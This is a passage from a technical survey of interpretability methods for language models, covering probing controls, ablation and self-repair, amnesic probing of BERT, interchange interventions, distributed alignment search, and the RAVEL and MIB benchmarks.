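Results from control tasks can also conflict with those from other tests. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe is a trained prompt that makes a language model produce the labels itself. It scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This gap made it appear the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite.

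Researchers still use probes, often with controls designed to rule out a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

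Even a very simple probe can read something that the network ignores, as the one that reads h₂ does.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding sets three conditions for saying that a network's activation patterns represent a property of its input:

1. Information: the patterns carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: it must be possible, at least in principle, for a pattern to represent the property wrongly.

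A successful probe establishes the first condition. To establish the second, an intervention must reduce the information without changing the rest of the pattern, and the network must then perform worse. In Harding's example, BERT fills in the blank in "The man with the children ___ at us". If BERT uses grammatical number, removing that information should make "waves" and "wave" about equally likely. The main difficulty with ablation is removing the information without changing the rest of the pattern.

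Nobody knows in advance how later layers read the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The intervention has to reduce the information available to every plausible stand-in. Harding suggests that these probes should be accurate, linear and no larger than necessary. This is a separate reason to limit a probe's power, because a large probe might read a pattern in a way that the later layers cannot. In the two-number example, the intervention would have to remove the information from both h₁ and h₂. The network would then choose the verb form less accurately, and the researcher could correctly conclude that it uses grammatical number, but not whether it relies on h₁ or h₂ to do so.

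The third condition allows representations to explain mistakes. Suppose a model continues "The key next to the cabinets" with "are". Its activation pattern may realise "plural" even though the subject is singular, and the later layers may respond to it as they do to other plural patterns. This explanation works only if the coarse-graining map gives the pattern a value that can differ from the correct label. A probe does this, but when it disagrees with the label, the probe itself may be wrong. If the verb tends to match the probe's output in such cases, misrepresentation becomes more likely, but confirming it still requires an intervention.

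A model can also encode the right information and still give the wrong answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures this gap on questions about cause and effect as the accuracy of a linear probe minus the accuracy of the model's yes/no answers. It treats the answer as encoded only if the probe's reading also reverses when the evidence in the question reverses, and control probes stay at chance.

Philosophers disagree about whether the third condition is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. *Use and usability* (2026) adds a stage between information and use, where the information has a form and location that the rest of the system could use. If only linearly readable information counts as usable, even the best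 linear probe may make errors, and some of these could count as misrepresentations. Location also matters because if no later token's attention picks up the grammatical number stored at "man", that information cannot reach the verb, even though a probe can still read it at "man".

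## Ablation: what the output loses when a feature is removed

Ablation removes a feature from a network and measures how much worse the output becomes. This tests whether the network uses the feature, which probing cannot show. The method resembles a gene knockout, one of the biological interventions that Millière and Buckner compare with experiments on networks. If the output gets worse, the network was using something that the ablation removed. Identifying what that was takes more work, as does explaining why an output didn't change.

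### What replaces the original pattern

A layer always holds some numbers, so a researcher who removes one pattern must replace it with another. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) lists four kinds of replacement. The last column of the table shows the result of each replacement when the original pattern realised "plural".

| Ablation | Replacement | Grammatical number afterwards |
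|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Whatever value the coarse-graining map gives to zeros |
| Mean | The average pattern over many inputs | Somewhere between singular and plural |
| Noise | The pattern from the same input with random noise added | Often still plural if the noise is weak |
| Resampling | The pattern from another input, chosen at random | Singular or plural, as often as each occurs |

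The zero vector may not be neutral between singular and plural. A linear probe gives it a score equal to the probe's constant b, so it counts as plural if b is positive and as singular if b is negative.

McGrath and colleagues consider resampling the most principled choice because every replacement is a pattern that some real input produces. But some replacements leave the feature unchanged. If half the other inputs have plural subjects, half the replacements for a plural pattern are plural too. A network whose verb always follows the pattern would then be wrong only half the time, even though every singular replacement makes the verb singular. The effects also vary a lot between replacements, so researchers need many samples.

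Mean ablation and resampling can give opposite results. Suppose a component's output is 2 for half of the inputs and −2 for the rest, and the next layer uses only its absolute value. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0, which the next layer never receives in ordinary runs, so it may do serious damage. Resampling always supplies 2 or −2, so the model's output doesn't change. The next layer needs the component to be active, but uses none of the information that distinguishes one input from another.

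### Erasing a feature from a pattern

Replacing a whole component removes everything it carries. To remove a single property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used a method called iterative null-space projection:

1. Train a linear probe, with weights w, to read the property from the patterns.
2. Remove the part of each pattern that lies along w: h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.
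3. Train a new probe on the altered patterns and repeat, until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

After step 2, w·h′ is zero for every pattern, so the old probe gives them all the same score. The method's name refers to the probe's null space, so the network's later layers may still respond to changes within it.

The two-number layer from the discussion of probing shows why repeating the removal matters. The next layer uses the first number to choose the verb, but the best probe reads only the second. Removing the probe's direction sets the second number to zero and doesn't change the verb. A researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the network does not use grammatical number. A second probe can still read grammatical number perfectly from what remains, and removing its direction leaves (0, 0) for every subject, so the network can no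 longer choose between "is" and "are".

The second removal also destroyed the difference between "the men" and "the balloons", whose first numbers were 3 and 1, though that difference has nothing to do with grammatical number. Each projection removes everything along a direction, whatever the probe was trained to detect. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each erasure with removing the same number of random directions. If the random removal does as much harm, the experiment gives no evidence that the network uses the property.

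### Amnesic probing of BERT

Elazar and colleagues erased six properties, one at a time, from BERT's last layer, which holds 768 numbers for each token. Before any erasure, BERT predicted words with 94 per cent accuracy when given the whole sentence, including the word to be predicted.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
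|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify where phrases start and end much more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59 per cent of the time. Yet erasing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last.

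They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance (p = 0.871). The figures in the table give a rank correlation of −0.09 between probe accuracy and the word accuracy lost. But with only six properties, a correlation would have to be about 0.89 in magnitude to be statistically significant. Subtracting the loss from random removal first raises the correlation to 0.58. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also uneven, because the erasures removed between 22 and 738 directions. The phrase boundaries are a good counterexample to the idea that a model must use any property a probe detects accurately. But the experiment is too small to establish whether more accurate probes tend to find more important properties.

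In a harder version, BERT had to predict hidden words from their context, and it was right 57 per cent of the time. Erasing the broad part of speech lowered this to 33 per cent, while random removal lowered it only to 55. Accuracy fell most on small grammatical words, from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions and from 82 to 17 on determiners such as "the". On nouns it fell only from 43 to 34. At 12,700 places where the text had a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it, in one case replacing "and" with "rotate". These are the mistakes to expect from a model that can no longer distinguish parts of speech, so they are better evidence of what the erasure removed than the overall drop in accuracy is.

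### Separate encodings for nouns and verbs

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues applied the same method to agreement. They took sentences from Wikipedia, hid the verb, and counted BERT as right if it gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then erased grammatical number at one of two positions, the subject noun or the hidden verb.

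| Layer | Accuracy lost, number erased at the noun | Accuracy lost, number erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 points | 1 point |
| 5 | 29 points | 0 points |
| 7 | 9 points | 0 points |
| 8 | 4 points | 0 points |
| 9 | 0 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 0 points | 29 points |
| 11 | 0 points | 33 points |
| 12 | 0 points | 23 points |

Removing an equal number of random directions never caused a loss of more than 1 point at these layers. The pattern fits Hao and Linzen's finding that number moves from the subject's position to the verb's as BERT processes a sentence. It also shows that an ablation can easily miss a feature. A researcher who erased number only at the noun in layer 10 would find no loss, because the verb's position already has the information.

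The probes for nouns and verbs had different directions, which were roughly opposite in the first six layers and mostly perpendicular later. Lasri and colleagues tested whether this difference affected BERT's output by swapping the erasures. They removed the verb directions at the noun and the noun directions at the masked verb, and neither change did any harm. They conclude that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs. The two encodings cannot be exact opposites, because projecting out a direction also removes its opposite, so either erasure would have removed both encodings.

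Probing alone could have suggested that nouns and verbs share an encoding of number, since one probe trained on both could predict number for either. The swap is also a stricter control than removing random directions, because the directions it removes carry real grammatical information. BERT still chooses the verb as accurately as before when they are removed.

### Self-repair

Even an ablation at the right place and layer can leave the output nearly intact, possibly because erasure removes only what a linear probe can detect. When Elazar and colleagues erased broad part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers may have rebuilt the information from traces that linear probes can't detect, or from neighbouring words.

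McGrath and colleagues measured a similar recovery in the output of a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and looked at the score of the word the model ranked first. For each layer they compared two quantities:

- The direct effect is the change in the score when a researcher replaces the layer's output but holds every later component at its original value.
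- The total effect is the change when the later components can respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer's output should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. In one example, ablating the attention sublayer of layer 18 caused the one in layer 20 to add more to the score. Perceptrons in late layers, which often lower the top word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. If a layer there added 2 points to the score for "baseball", removing it would lower that score by only about 0.6. The response was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the direct effect accounted for 92 per cent of its variance.

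Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors redundant components. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it.

The 70 per cent combines two mechanisms with different implications. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a component that adds x to a word's score while a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x, which was the first component's net contribution all along. Suppose instead that a backup component adds 0.7x only when the first component is missing. The ablation again lowers the score by 0.3x, but in ordinary runs the first component contributes the full x. McGrath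 and colleagues found that attention layers responded more to ablations early in the network, while at layer 23 almost all of the response came from perceptrons that stopped cancelling. The small loss at that layer may therefore be a fair measure of what the ablated layer contributes.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found such cancelling without any ablation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had just added. The cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When the contribution was removed, the next layer often added something in the missing direction, especially early in the network. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a whole contribution creates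 unnatural states, and that the response to removal may be a separate form of self-repair. GPT-2 shows self-repair but not the reversal between neighbouring layers, so the reversal cannot fully explain self-repair.

### How much of the repair comes from normalisation

Part of the apparent repair is arithmetic. Before a model calculates its word scores, a normalisation step divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to its length. An ablation often makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

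new score = (S/S′) × (old score + direct effect of the ablation)

Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, of which one attention head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, multiplying by it gives a new score of 14.79. The score therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct effect was greatest. The ratio was above 1 for 91 per cent of these tokens with resampling, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct word's score, even though that head had been supporting the word.

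They estimate that normalisation accounts for around 30 per cent, but they describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and as a share of the repair in another. For example, if later components restored 70 per cent of the direct effect, 30 per cent of that effect would be 43 per cent of the repair. They also capped the figure for each token between 0 and 100 per cent, which turns negative values into zeros and can raise the average. They treat the estimate as a rough indication.

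The rest of the repair was real but inconsistent. In tests on general text, models from several families partly compensated when many of their later-layer heads were removed, but the amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the removed head's original effect. Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the normalisation factor fixed.

The effect of this artefact also depends on which output is measured. The final division scales all the scores by nearly the same factor, so it can change the size of the gap between "are" and "is" but should not reverse it. Lasri and colleagues counted how often BERT preferred the correct verb form, which makes their results less vulnerable to the artefact than a measurement of one word's score.

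### Overdetermination and joint ablation

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough without the others. If two stones hit a window at the same moment, and either would have broken it, removing one stone at a time would suggest that neither mattered. *Representation in large language models* requires, among other conditions, that a state play a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour to count as a representation. If two pathways in a network can each make the verb plural, ablating them one at a time will wrongly suggest that neither plays such a role.

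A researcher can rerun a network on exactly the same input with either or both pathways removed, which nobody can do with an event like the broken window. The researcher can also remove one pathway while holding the other at its original value.

Suppose a network's score for "are" minus its score for "is" equals A + B − 1, and the network outputs "are" when this difference is above zero. For singular subjects, A and B are both 0, so the difference is −1 and the verb is "is". For plural subjects, the network could be wired in two ways. In the first, A and B are both 2. In the second, A is 2 and B is 0, but B rises to 2 if A is removed. The table gives the difference for a plural subject.

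| Intervention | Both pathways always active | B active only when A is missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 ("are") | 1 ("are") |
| Remove A | 1 ("are") | 1 ("are") |
| Remove B | 1 ("are") | 1 ("are") |
| Remove both | −1 ("is") | −1 ("is") |
| Remove A and hold B at its original value | 1 ("are") | −1 ("is") |

Removing either pathway alone does not change the verb. Removing both makes the verb "is" for every subject, so the information that the subject's number carries about the verb falls from 1 bit to 0. The joint ablation shows that the pathways matter, but only the last row distinguishes the two networks. In the second network, B does nothing in ordinary runs, so keeping it inactive shows A's whole contribution.

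In the first network, removing either pathway lowers the score from 3 to 1, so recording the score as well as the verb would have given an early warning. In the second network, even the score stays the same.

Lasri and colleagues blocked BERT's attention to the subject noun, so that no other token could receive information from it. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect on subject-verb agreement, but blocking it in layers 2 to 8 together lowered accuracy by up to about 40 per cent. When they blocked only the hidden verb's attention to the noun, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent. Much of the information must therefore reach the verb through other words in the sentence.

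Joint ablation is practical only when a researcher has some idea of which parts to combine. BERT has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The parts that compensate can also change with the input. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no last-layer neuron was among the ten strongest compensators for more than 16 per cent of the tokens they examined. A list of compensating parts from one set of prompts may therefore miss those that matter in another, and a small loss after a few joint ablations is still weak evidence that a feature is unused.

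### Large losses without specificity

A large loss can be just as misleading. Erasing grammatical relations cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94 to 7 per cent, but the erasure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions cut accuracy to 12 per cent. When the words were hidden from the model, accuracy was 4.7 per cent after either removal. Hardly any information of any kind can survive such a removal, so the loss is poor evidence that BERT relies on grammatical relations in particular.

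Elazar and colleagues used a further control for this problem. After each erasure, they gave BERT the correct value of the missing property and retrained its final step. With the words visible, accuracy returned to 97 per cent for the broad part of speech but only to 74 for grammatical relations, so the second erasure had removed much more than intended. Full recovery does not prove that an erasure removed only the intended property, because the correct label can also give BERT information it never had. When the words were hidden, for example, supplying the broad part of speech raised accuracy to 66 per cent, well above the original 57. Elazar and colleagues accept that the erasure may still have removed unrelated information and that the label made up for the loss.

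Ablating random directions as a control does not rule out that the feature is something many tasks need, because the random directions may miss it too. A cell without RNA polymerase makes no mRNA, yet the polymerase does not determine the mRNA's sequence. A network may likewise have a component that locates the subject of a sentence. Removing it would ruin subject-verb agreement, pronoun choice and perhaps verb choice, although it carries no information about number. Researchers can detect some of these cases by measuring other outputs, as Hao and Linzen did when they checked BERT's predictions for words without grammatical number.

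Suppose the score for "are" minus the score for "is" equals g × n, where n is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and g is 1 whenever a verb comes next. Ablating either variable by setting it to zero makes this difference zero, so the network has to guess and its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Researchers can distinguish the effects of n and g only by changing each to another nonzero value. Changing n from 1 to −1 turns "are" into "is", while changing g from 1 to 2 only raises the probability of the verb the network already favoured.

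## Interchange interventions: swapping a feature between two inputs

An interchange intervention replaces a feature's value with the value from the same network's run on another input, rather than removing the feature. The researcher copies only the part of the network's state thought to carry the feature.

### One swap, step by step

Suppose a model continues "The man in the park" with "runs" and "The dogs by the river" with "bark". The sentence about the man is the base input, and the one about the dogs is the source input. A researcher thinks that grammatical number lies along a direction u in the activation pattern at the last token after a certain layer. The test has four steps:

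1. Run the source input and record how far its pattern lies along u.
2. Run the base input as far as the same layer.
3. Replace the base pattern's value along u with the source's value.
4. Let the remaining layers run and read the output.

If u has length 1, h_b is the base pattern and h_s is the source pattern, the new pattern is

h(new) = h_b + (u·h_s − u·h_b) u

In an example with two-number patterns, u is (0.6, 0.8), the base pattern is (1, −2) and the source pattern is (−0.2, 1.4). Their values along u are −1 and 1, so the swap adds 2u to the base pattern, which gives (2.2, −0.4). The value along (0.8, −0.6), the direction at right angles to u, stays 2, so anything the base pattern holds there is intact. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this formula with several directions at once.

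The verb should change its form but still be the verb that suits the man:

| Output after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "run" | The copied part carries number and not the choice of verb |
| "runs" | The copied part does not control number here |
| "bark" | The copied part carries both number and the choice of verb |
| "barks" | The copied part carries the choice of verb but not number |

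A single successful swap shows that one plural value, taken from a sentence about dogs, can produce "run" in a sentence about a man. The researcher then repeats the swap with "balloons", "my oldest friends" and many other sources. Each provides a different realiser of "plural", so if nearly all of them produce "run", any realiser would probably have the same effect. Swaps between two singular subjects test conditional irrelevance more directly, because they change the realiser without changing the feature's value. The verb should still be "runs".

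The choice of pairs determines what a swap can test. Solinsky and Pakhomov used pairs that differed only in number, so their swaps measured how much each autoencoder unit contributes, but not whether a plural value from one noun works when swapped into another.

Each copied value also comes from a real input, which is an advantage over Hao and Linzen's exaggerated push. But combining base and source values may create a state that no input produces.

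### Causal abstraction

The researcher's hypothesis about the verb is a small causal model in which the noun determines grammatical number, and number determines the verb's form. The theory of causal abstraction defines when such a model is an accurate simplification of a network.

A researcher can find the result of an intervention in two ways. One is to change the network's activations, run the network and describe the output coarsely, for example as "plural verb". The other is to describe the input and the change coarsely first ("singular subject, number set to plural") and work out the result in the small model. If both always give the same answer, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network.

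Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state this as an equation. In slightly simplified notation, it is

τ(N[i](x)) = M[τ(i)](τ(x))

N is the network, M is the small model, x is an input and i is an intervention. The coarse-graining map τ here applies to inputs, interventions and outputs as well as to activation patterns. On the left, the intervention comes before the coarse-graining, and on the right it comes after. The equation must hold for every input and every intervention.

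Conditional irrelevance follows from this definition. If i₁ and i₂ insert different realisers of "plural", both correspond to the same intervention in the small model. The right-hand side is therefore the same for both, so the left-hand side must be too.

Whether the equation holds depends on which part of the network the researcher matches with each variable. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that decides whether two statements, p and q, are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it calculates

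h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It is right for all four inputs. A researcher might guess that h₁ carries p and h₂ carries q. To test this, take a base input in which only q is true, so that h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94, and copy h₁ from a source input in which both are true, where it is 0.60. In the small model, p is now true and the answer should be "true". In the network, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer is "false".

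The guess fails only because the network's two numbers are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates them back, swaps the first coordinate and restores the rotation, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ becomes 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as the small model predicts.

### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Earlier researchers tried one group of neurons after another, which takes a lot of computation and fails if the feature is spread across neurons that also carry other features. Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation by making trial swaps.

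An alignment map is an invertible function that turns activations into coordinates in which features can be swapped. In DAS it is a rotation R, and the researcher decides how many coordinates, k, the feature may occupy. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a base input and a source input, and use the small model to work out what the network should output after the swap.
2. Rotate both activation patterns, copy the first k coordinates from source to base, and rotate the result back:

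   h(new) = R⁻¹[first k coordinates of Rh_s, remaining coordinates of Rh_b]

3. Run the rest of the network and calculate the loss, −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the predicted output.
4. Adjust R slightly to reduce the loss.

If the prediction is "run" and the network gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30 with natural logarithms. At 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The network's own weights never change, so training only searches for a better description of what is already in the network. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method so that training also determines k.

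The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the small model predicts. Geiger and colleagues use it because perfect agreement is unlikely in networks trained on complicated tasks.

DAS chooses its rotation to make swaps succeed, so a researcher needs to know how well it can do on a network that has not learned the feature. Geiger and colleagues applied it to networks with random weights, which did no better than chance on the task. DAS could not raise swap accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because there was more random structure to search. Non-linear alignment maps can fit far more than a rotation can.

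### The equality task

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task from psychology. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

The answer is true when both pairs of objects match or neither does. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, but A, B, C, C is false. Each object was a random vector, and a three-layer network learned to answer perfectly, even for vectors that were not in its training data.

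The natural small model computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. If the base is A, A, B, B and the source is C, D, E, E, copying the left pair's result from the source should change the network's answer from "true" to "false", although no object in the base has changed. "Matching" can also be realised in an enormous number of ways, since any two identical vectors will do.

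Geiger and colleagues compared this small model with two others that also solve the task. One computes only the left pair's result before the final step. The other stores the first object and does all the computation in the final step. The table gives each model's best accuracy across the sizes they tried, where chance is about 50 per cent.

| What the swap copies | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Best group of neurons, layer 1 |
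|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results for both pairs | 100% | 67% | 53% | 60% |
| Result for the left pair | 99% | 65% | 50% | 64% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 55% | 52% | 50% |

These models can't be told apart by the network's ordinary answers, because all three are always right. The swaps rule out the model that stores the first object. They also locate the comparisons in the first layer. Accuracy is lower in later layers, probably because the network has already combined the two results. All these accuracies may be a little high, since they are the best of three attempts and come from the swaps used in training.

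A successful swap does not show what the copied part contains. That part might hold the two objects themselves, which later layers might then compare. Geiger and colleagues therefore trained a second rotation to find the first object's identity within the part that carried the left pair's result. It reached only 51 per cent accuracy, so the network seems to store the result without the objects.

A BERT model gave the opposite result. It classified whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Swapping the relation between the two words at layer 9 produced the predicted output 100 per cent of the time. But a second rotation could split the copied part of the activation into one piece for each word, with an accuracy of 97 to 98 per cent. BERT had stored the words, and the relation was only a coarse description of them. The relation still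 completely controls this output, but an output that depends on the particular words could differ between word pairs with the same relation.

### What an accuracy of 90 per cent leaves open

Suppose swapping grammatical number between random sentences produces the predicted verb form 90 per cent of the time. If half the source sentences are plural and the errors are spread evenly between singular and plural sources, the mutual information between the source's number and the verb form is only 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1 bit. If all the errors occur with singular sources, it is 0.61 bits. Accuracy therefore makes the swaps look more effective than mutual information does.

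The errors may also come from a few realisers that always fail. In the eight-pattern network, where "you" is singular but leads to "are", swapping whole patterns would give the predicted verb 87.5 per cent of the time, and every failure would involve "you". If "you" made up only 1 per cent of the singular cases, accuracy would rise to 99.5 per cent, but using that pattern to set the feature to singular would still fail every time. Real models may have many such exceptions. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that success at agreement varies with the noun and verb, and that some models favour the more common form of a rare verb.

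A swap that does nothing can still get a high average accuracy. If the subjects are both singular or both plural in nine pairs out of ten, the correct verb form stays the same in those pairs, so a network that handles agreement correctly will score 90 per cent even when the swap has no effect. *PLOT* (2026) therefore reports separate accuracies for swaps that should change the variable and swaps that should not, and criticises earlier work for mixing the two.

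The result may not extend to other inputs either. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) studied multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2b, where the feature is the position of the correct option. For example, if a question has options labelled X, C, P and A and the second is correct, copying the position from a question whose fourth option is correct should change the answer from C to A. Swaps trained with letters as labels worked 92 to 96 per cent of the time when the source question had digits instead. They worked only 45 to 49 per cent of the time when the base question had digits, although the model answered 95 per cent of such questions correctly. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the model does not rely on the copied part alone when the labels are digits.

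Finally, accuracy is usually based only on the network's top answer. Two swaps that both make "run" the most likely word count equally, even if one gives it a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3 while raising the probability of many unsuitable words. Muratore and Mathis found a case where this changes how swaps rank. They learned one set of directions from the correct answers to school science questions and another from the model's own probabilities for the options. They measured how closely each swap reproduced the answer and probabilities from the source run.

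| Measure | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the correct result | 71.5% | 70.0% |
| Distance from the source's probabilities (KL divergence) | 0.090 | 0.020 |
| Source's answer copied when the model had got the source question wrong | 72.1% | 85.9% |

The directions with higher accuracy were worse at carrying the model's actual state, particularly its mistakes. Probability-based measures can detect such differences. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) scores a swap by how much it raises the probability of the predicted continuation.

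### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for both the intended change and side effects. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A city's attributes include its country, language and continent.

To test a proposed continent feature, a researcher copies it from a run that mentions Tokyo into one that mentions Paris. The prompt "Paris is in the continent of" should now lead to "Asia", but "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French". Huang and colleagues calculate two scores:

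- Cause is the share of swaps after which the network gives the source's value for the target attribute.
- Iso is the share of swaps after which it still gives the base's value for a different attribute.

The Cause score relates to Woodward's range of influence, but it does not reflect how many values the attribute has. Perfect control gives a score of 100 per cent whether the attribute has two equally likely values (1 bit) or 64 (6 bits).

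Iso covers only half of one-to-one specificity. Neither score measures whether another part of the network could change the answer about the continent just as well.

Each method's overall score is the average of its Cause and Iso scores. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, with each method tested on either entities (such as cities) or prompts that were not in its training data.

| What the swap copies | New entities | New prompts |
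|---|---|---|
| The whole pattern | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder units | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions from a probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Directions from DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions from DAS trained for both Cause and Iso | 60.1% | 65.6% |

On prompts that the model answers correctly, a swap that does nothing averages about 50, since its Iso is 100 per cent and its Cause is near zero. Copying the whole pattern therefore scores worse than leaving the network alone, and ordinary DAS scores only modestly better. Copying more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, so the average also does not show whether a method's weakness is low Cause or low Iso.

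All five supervised methods had trouble separating some attributes. Swapping a city's country also tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude changed together. Language and continent were separable. A model that treats Paris as a city in Japan may be right to change the language too, but Iso counts this as an error.

Separation also depended on the layer. For a city's country, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the combined score was highest. A researcher who tested only layer 8 would have concluded that the model mixes country with other attributes, although it separates them better at layer 16.

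### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

RAVEL covers facts about entities. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, included part of it in a broader benchmark, which has one track for finding the components behind a behaviour and another for finding causal variables. The causal-variable track has five tasks:

- In simple multiple-choice questions about colours, the variables are the correct option's position and its label.
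- In ARC, a set of school science questions, they are the same two variables.
- In two-digit addition, the variable is whether the units digits produce a carry.
- In RAVEL, the variables are a city's country, continent and language.
- In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", they are the identity and position of the name that the model should not repeat.

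A well-chosen pair of inputs can distinguish two variables that usually go together, such as an option's position and its label. Suppose the source's correct option is fourth and labelled D. In the question with options labelled X, C, P and A, copying the position should lead the model to answer A, while copying the label should lead it to answer D.

Mueller and colleagues compared copying the whole vector with copying selected neurons, principal components, autoencoder units or DAS directions. They used training swaps to select the neurons, components and units and to construct the DAS directions. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

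| What the swap copies | Position, colour questions | Position, science questions | Carry | City's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 46% (68%) | 47% (72%) | 35% (45%) | 47% (53%) |
| Autoencoder units | 58% (65%) | 55% (67%) | 38% (55%) | 50% (57%) |
| Principal components | 53% (74%) | 72% (83%) | 37% (56%) | 48% (54%) |
| Neurons | 66% (73%) | 69% (82%) | 47% (58%) | 53% (59%) |
| DAS directions | 77% (91%) | 74% (84%) | 54% (65%) | 58% (64%) |

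DAS's lead is unsurprising because it builds its directions for the variable in question. The comparison between autoencoder units and neurons is more informative, since the same procedure selected both. Autoencoder units averaged lower than neurons on all four variables, and the same was true in Gemma-2-2b. A unit that responds to something a person can name may therefore be no better for swapping a variable than a single neuron. Part of the problem may be that an autoencoder is invertible only if it reconstructs every pattern perfectly, as Huang and colleagues point out.

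A good score at one layer may mean little, as the whole-vector results show. Copying the whole vector at the best layer in Llama transferred the label of the correct option 100 per cent of the time on both kinds of question. Close to the output, a model has already computed its answer, so copying the whole vector copies the answer too.

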